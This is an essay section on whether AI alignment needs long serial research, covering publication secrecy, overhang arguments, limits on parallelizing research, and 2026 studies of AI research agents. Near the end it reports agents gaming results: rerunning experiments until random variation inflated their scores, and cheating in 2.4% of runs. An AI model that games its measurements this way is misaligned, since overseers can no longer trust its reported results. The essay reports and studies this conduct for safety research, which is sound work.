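People disagree most about interpretability, because understanding how a network works could help people both control it and improve it. In a 2023 forum debate, one participant asked for a single example of a major advance that had depended on interpretability research, and another suggested Hyena, a design for language models.

Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares every part of a text with every other part, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation. In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues replaced attention with operations whose computation grows much more slowly. Their smaller models matched the quality of standard ones with 20% less training computation. On texts of about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Hyena was 100 times as fast as a highly optimized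 version of attention.

Poli and colleagues do credit interpretability. To find out which properties of attention a replacement would need, they used simple tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". One task tests whether a model can spot a pattern from earlier in a text and continue it, an ability that researchers at Anthropic had studied. Interpretability helped the designers decide what to aim for and test, but it didn't give them the design. They also tested Hyena only on language models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which was small even then.

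Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, later said that, as far as he knew, no such advance had contributed to the best models. He didn't find this very reassuring. Few new designs of any kind last, so the lack of successes so far is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, gives interpretability more credit. It argues that researchers' close study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements, if one counts informal analysis as well as the more structured kind typical of the field. It also urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models. If they succeed, interpretability will become more useful for capabilities too.

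### Should researchers publish?

Soares wanted both niche and mainstream researchers to be careful about what they published, because a small chance of shortening timelines a lot can matter as much as a larger chance of shortening them a little. For example, a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by two years and a 50% chance of bringing it forward by two weeks both shorten timelines by about a week on average. He also thought that people who believe alignment has to wait for AGI do less damage at an organization committed to not advancing the public state of the art, and he gave Anthropic some praise for this reason.

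MIRI had adopted a stricter policy in 2018 of keeping its new research private unless someone decided there was a good reason to release it.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023), Soares still supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected it to produce serious capabilities advances before it produced enough understanding to save anyone, and he thought researchers would have to stop publishing before then. He wanted people from different organizations to form a network in which they could share results freely after promising not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it was much more important to keep explicitly capabilities-focused research private than interpretability research.

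One reader replied that secrecy would do more harm than Soares realized. A small group can keep interpretability progress to itself if it comes from one big insight, but not if it comes from thousands of people using and improving a software tool. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. In the 5-to-45-year illustration, those six months would lower the chance of finishing the serial work by 1.25 percentage points.

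Marius Hobbhahn and Chan made a fuller case for openness in April 2023. They argued that alignment probably needs many people to build on one another's work, and that newcomers have a harder time joining a field if they can't read its results. Publishing also brings feedback, and researchers check their work more carefully when they know others will see it. But Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that the more useful an interpretability result is for alignment, the more useful it will be for capabilities, so the lack of harm so far might only mean that interpretability research wasn't yet very good.

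They recommended deciding case by case whether to publish. Researchers could first show a risky result to a few trusted people, then perhaps post it on a specialist forum before submitting it to a conference. Researchers should be cautious by default, because nobody can take back an idea once it is on the internet. They should not assume that a more important publication will be harmless because five earlier ones were.

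Hobbhahn and Chan also collected other researchers' opinions. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought choosing good projects mattered more than deciding what to publish, since people probably shouldn't do research that would be harmful to publish. He worried that secrecy would paralyse the field and thought that newcomers worried far too much. On choosing projects, McKernon and Shovelain (2023) suggested in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* that it is safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because understanding how it plans could help someone make it plan better. They also thought it safer to make AI systems understandable to people than to other AI systems, which might use what they learned to improve themselves.

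Secrecy does the most damage to what Soares calls parallelizable research, which needs many people to share their results. It would do much less damage to serial research, such as four people working separately on long theoretical problems. But Soares also thinks that theory often advances when a new generation learns the existing concepts and then replaces them. Students can't do this with concepts that only a small network has seen, so too much secrecy could slow the serial work it is supposed to protect.

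By 2026, concern about speeding up other developers was also affecting what outsiders could learn about AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal evidence at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. If that doubled pace continued, 10 years of progress at the old rate would take 5, a far bigger loss of serial time than anyone has attributed to RLHF.

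Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Soares had asked for this kind of caution, although a company also has commercial reasons to keep such information from competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions in general terms. But researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret the evidence, and outsiders can't examine most of it to judge for themselves how much time is left.

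## Does alignment need decades of research done in sequence?

Soares's argument is weak if alignment doesn't need much serial research. One reader found the note persuasive, but only if success means a comprehensive theory of alignment. Researchers might instead develop techniques that work on AI systems up to a certain level of capability, without anyone fully understanding why. If those techniques work on AI about as capable as people, researchers could use it to help work out how to align something smarter.

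The reader called this "alignment escape velocity". Researchers need techniques for aligning each generation of AI before it arrives, and each aligned generation then helps them prepare for the next. The reader thought this would probably require an agreement not to build AI more powerful than people know how to align. It would also help if AI took several years to get from the level of a dull person to that of a genius, as the reader expected it to.

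The plan depends on AI speeding up alignment research about as much as it speeds up capabilities research. Suppose people need 5 years to learn how to align the next generation of AI and 6 years to build it. If that generation doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the following one takes 2.5 years to learn how to align and 3 years to build, so alignment stays ahead. But if it doubles the speed of alignment research and triples the speed of capabilities research, the following generation arrives after 2 years, half a year before anyone knows how to align it.

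Soares also expects an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations where its good behaviour does not. If so, alignment methods that worked on one generation of systems could fail on the next. Another reader dismissed this as a remnant of the old view that AI would become overwhelmingly powerful almost overnight. Christiano is between the two. He expects simple versions of RLHF to run into problems eventually, because people will struggle to judge the consequences of an AI's actions. But he thinks it's very unclear whether those problems will become fatal before or after AI has transformed society, including alignment research itself.

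MIRI would also accept less than a perfect theory. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept any method that got an AGI to carry out a major task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't believe that current techniques can meet even that standard.

### Mathematics or engineering?

All of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical work, which another reader called almost unique among human activities in how much of it has to be done in sequence. Engineering is much easier to divide up, and the reader pointed to how quickly technology advances in wartime.

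Someone who shared Soares's view replied that the choice of examples was no coincidence. Nobody knows what aligning an AGI would involve, even in principle, so alignment is very far from a well-specified engineering problem. If researchers invent a framework that makes it one, an enormous number of engineers could work on it in parallel.

The atomic bomb gives some support to both sides. The United States tested one less than seven years after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, which shows how much a large workforce can speed up engineering. But physicists had already spent about four decades on the theory behind the bomb.

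Christiano thinks people can start building before they have such a theory. In his view, most fields make progress by solving real problems one at a time, and people can implement complicated schemes by taking small steps and fixing what goes wrong. He says Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment proposals as too complicated to work in practice, without much regard for what it is like to get things working.

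Small steps help only if people can tell when a step has failed. The engineers who built the bomb could see whether it exploded. Christiano acknowledges that RLHF trains models to avoid things that look bad, and that some bad things look fine. Whether alignment is ready for engineering therefore depends a lot on how many of the important failures people can detect.

### Are all years worth the same?

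In Soares's toy model, a year of serial work does the same good whenever it happens. Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when people have systems that are much closer to being dangerous. Researchers could then study systems that actually have problems such as reward hacking, where an AI finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted. He argues that bringing AGI a week closer in 2018 did little harm because people weren't doing much that week to reduce the risk.

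Christiano also thinks that slowing down now can create an overhang, meaning unused potential that makes progress faster later. If safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then reacted more abruptly when they realized their mistake. Similarly, he would much rather the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because developers who start out spending less have more room to increase their spending quickly. He thinks these effects cancel out most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF.

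One reader of Soares's note argued that the most important period is the one between people understanding roughly what will lead to AGI and AI becoming far smarter than they are. The reader thought each doubling of this period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future, and that keeping real systems close to the limit of what is technically possible might lengthen it. Another reader asked why capabilities research by safety-minded people would lengthen the period, since it might bring its end forward as much as its beginning.

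Suppose a year of safety work in the final period is worth five years of it now, and a project brings AGI forward by two years. If the final period stays the same length, the project removes two ordinary years. To make up for that, it has to lengthen the final period by six months. The time before the final period would then be 2.5 years shorter, and the extra six months would be worth 2.5 ordinary years.

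Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, agreed that some safety work is possible only near the end of AGI development. For example, nobody can check an AGI's source code for bugs before the code is written. But that stage will come sooner or later anyway, so he saw no reason to hurry. He compared bringing it forward by a number of years to having every alignment researcher hibernate for that long and then go back to work.

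A critic replied that hardly anyone believes in hurrying for such a crude reason. Byrnes then discussed the overhang argument at greater length but still rejected it, because it depends on guessing which bottlenecks will come and in what order. One writer had considered a better understanding of the brain harmful because it would shorten the final period. Byrnes replied that the same understanding could make that period start sooner, which is what people who worry about an overhang want. He also thought there was already far more computing power than AGI would need once someone knew how to build it. If so, it is too late to prevent the overhang by hurrying.

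Like Soares, Byrnes expected researchers to be short of time in the final period. He thought it could take years to build research tools, train new people and get experts to agree on counterintuitive ideas, as it did with plate tectonics. Researchers might also discover that the whole approach to building AGI was wrong, with no time left to start again. So even if Christiano is right that most useful experiments will happen late, the concepts needed to interpret them may have to come earlier.

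Another of Byrnes's readers suggested a reason to hurry that doesn't involve an overhang. In early 2023 perhaps three companies had the most powerful models, and one of them, Anthropic, was largely focused on safety. If AI had started automating research then, about a third of that research might have gone into safety. Two years later, five more companies with less interest in safety might have similar models, and the share would fall to an eighth. The reader admitted that this assumes AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous, and suspected that theoretical insights would require extremely capable models.

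### Can AI researchers compress serial time?

Anthropic has suggested that thousands of AI researchers working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, explains why there may be a limit to this speedup. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing.

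Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell thinks this can't hold for arbitrarily many researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort is *E* = min(*R*, *P*), where *R* is the supply of research inputs and *P* is the amount that parallelization technology can put to use at once. If *P* is enough for 1,000 researchers, a million researchers achieve no more than 1,000 would until *P* increases.

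When AI automates AI research, better AI increases *R*, which leads to still better AI. What happens next depends on how fast *P* grows:

- If *P* grows at least as fast as *R*, parallelization doesn't hold anything back, and the usual models' predictions about an explosion in progress still apply.
- If *P* grows more slowly than *R* but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
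- If *P* grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research isn't perfectly parallelizable. Experiments have serial depth, because many computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but finishing each one sooner takes something like faster chips. Researchers also have to coordinate to avoid duplicating work and to learn from one another's results.

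AIs that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and don't need years of education. But today's copies tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Soares had the opposite problem with human alignment researchers, who all wanted to pursue different research directions.

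The model has mixed implications for Soares's argument. If a lack of parallelization technology slows capabilities research, alignment researchers will have more years to work. But if alignment research is harder to parallelize than capabilities research, a sudden supply of AI agents that can do research will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Yudkowsky made the same argument about economic growth in 2013, with a richer and larger workforce in place of AI agents.

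AI could also shorten serial research by thinking faster or choosing better ideas to try. Suppose one of the 25-year chunks in Soares's toy model consists of 20 years of thinking and 5 years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person would finish it in 7 years, even if nobody found a way to divide it up. The AI would spend 5 of those years waiting, so making it even faster would help much less.

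### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another AI model took 17 more hours to write a version that a computer could check.

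If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 agent-years of work. The serial part of Soares's toy model happens to be the same size, and it takes at least 25 years. The agents' actual total was lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through.

The agents had the advantage of a precisely stated problem. OpenAI gave separate groups the official versions of it, some requiring a proof that fluids always behave well and others a proof that they sometimes don't. Staff also used an AI coding tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on, so people helped with the coordination that Trammell considers a bottleneck.

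The agents also had a strategy to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces it to the mathematicians Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. Most people in the field were relying on computer simulations, but Martínez-Zoroa developed a different approach in his 2021 dissertation. He and Córdoba combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that has a singularity. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. However, their result relied on an irregular outside force pushing the fluid, and the prize problem required a smooth force.

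Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* covers a dispute over how OpenAI reached its result so quickly. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had announced AI-assisted results on closely related problems 12 hours earlier, suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from his work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba.

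Two people had therefore spent years finding a new way to look at the problem, which is the part of the work that most resembles what Soares thinks alignment needs. The AI agents then did in days what might have taken people many more years. This is good evidence that AI can greatly shorten research once somebody has the right concepts, even when the remaining steps are very hard, but much weaker evidence that AI can come up with those concepts. Alignment also has nothing like the official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, and as a defender of Soares's note pointed out, deductive proof can't settle whether a system is aligned.

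AI agents did much worse when they had to invent a method for training AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly it ran, and Sol seems to have copied older techniques to get that gain. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

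Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation gave them a better score, even though their own reasoning indicated that this would inflate their results. Two newer models failed to match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. So the agents had trouble carrying out ideas as well as thinking of them. The company Prime Intellect found something similar when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of a language model. Some models did much better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

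Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested a broader range of research skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI usage to work on it, and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

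The most relevant failure for Soares's argument is that the agents were bad at abandoning an approach. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that, even though they had more than half their budget left when they finished. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Soares thinks alignment may require people to throw out the field's basic concepts several times, which is much harder than dropping one research plan.

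This was only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach. But a second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. AI is improving quickly, so later models may not make them.

AI agents have already done well at alignment research with a clear measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten problems in small language models, including deception and reward hacking. The agents had up to 48 hours per problem and could see how each attempt scored. On average, they took 6 hours to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results. But an agent cost about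 $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with ones where success is hard to judge, such as finding information a model has but leaves out of its answers. If AI can cheaply do the measurable part of alignment, which is also the easiest to parallelize, it makes even less sense to give up serial time to get more of it done. Their agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. With these cases and the inflated scores in Owen and Bye's experiment, researchers can now study the kind of reward hacking Christiano was waiting for, so by his reasoning, losing a year now is worse than losing one in 2018.

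There may not be many years left for alignment research. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. This suggests Trammell's limit isn't yet slowing capabilities research much, though it could later. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

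### Gaining years by halting development

In his 2022 note, Soares asked researchers not to shorten the time left for alignment research, and he now wants governments to extend it. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using current AI systems.

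A halt that limited only training runs could create the overhang Christiano worries about. Chips and ideas could build up during the halt, and developers could use them to make a sudden leap when it ended. Prohibiting dangerous research as well would reduce this problem, but wouldn't remove it if chipmakers kept increasing the world's computing power.

A halt could do far more for serial research than holding back individual projects. In the earlier 5-to-45-year illustration, the chance of finishing the serial work is 12.5% if AGI is 10 years away. A 20-year halt would raise that chance to 62.5%, as long as alignment research continued throughout. A researcher who holds back a project that would have brought AGI forward by three days raises the chance by about 0.02 percentage points.
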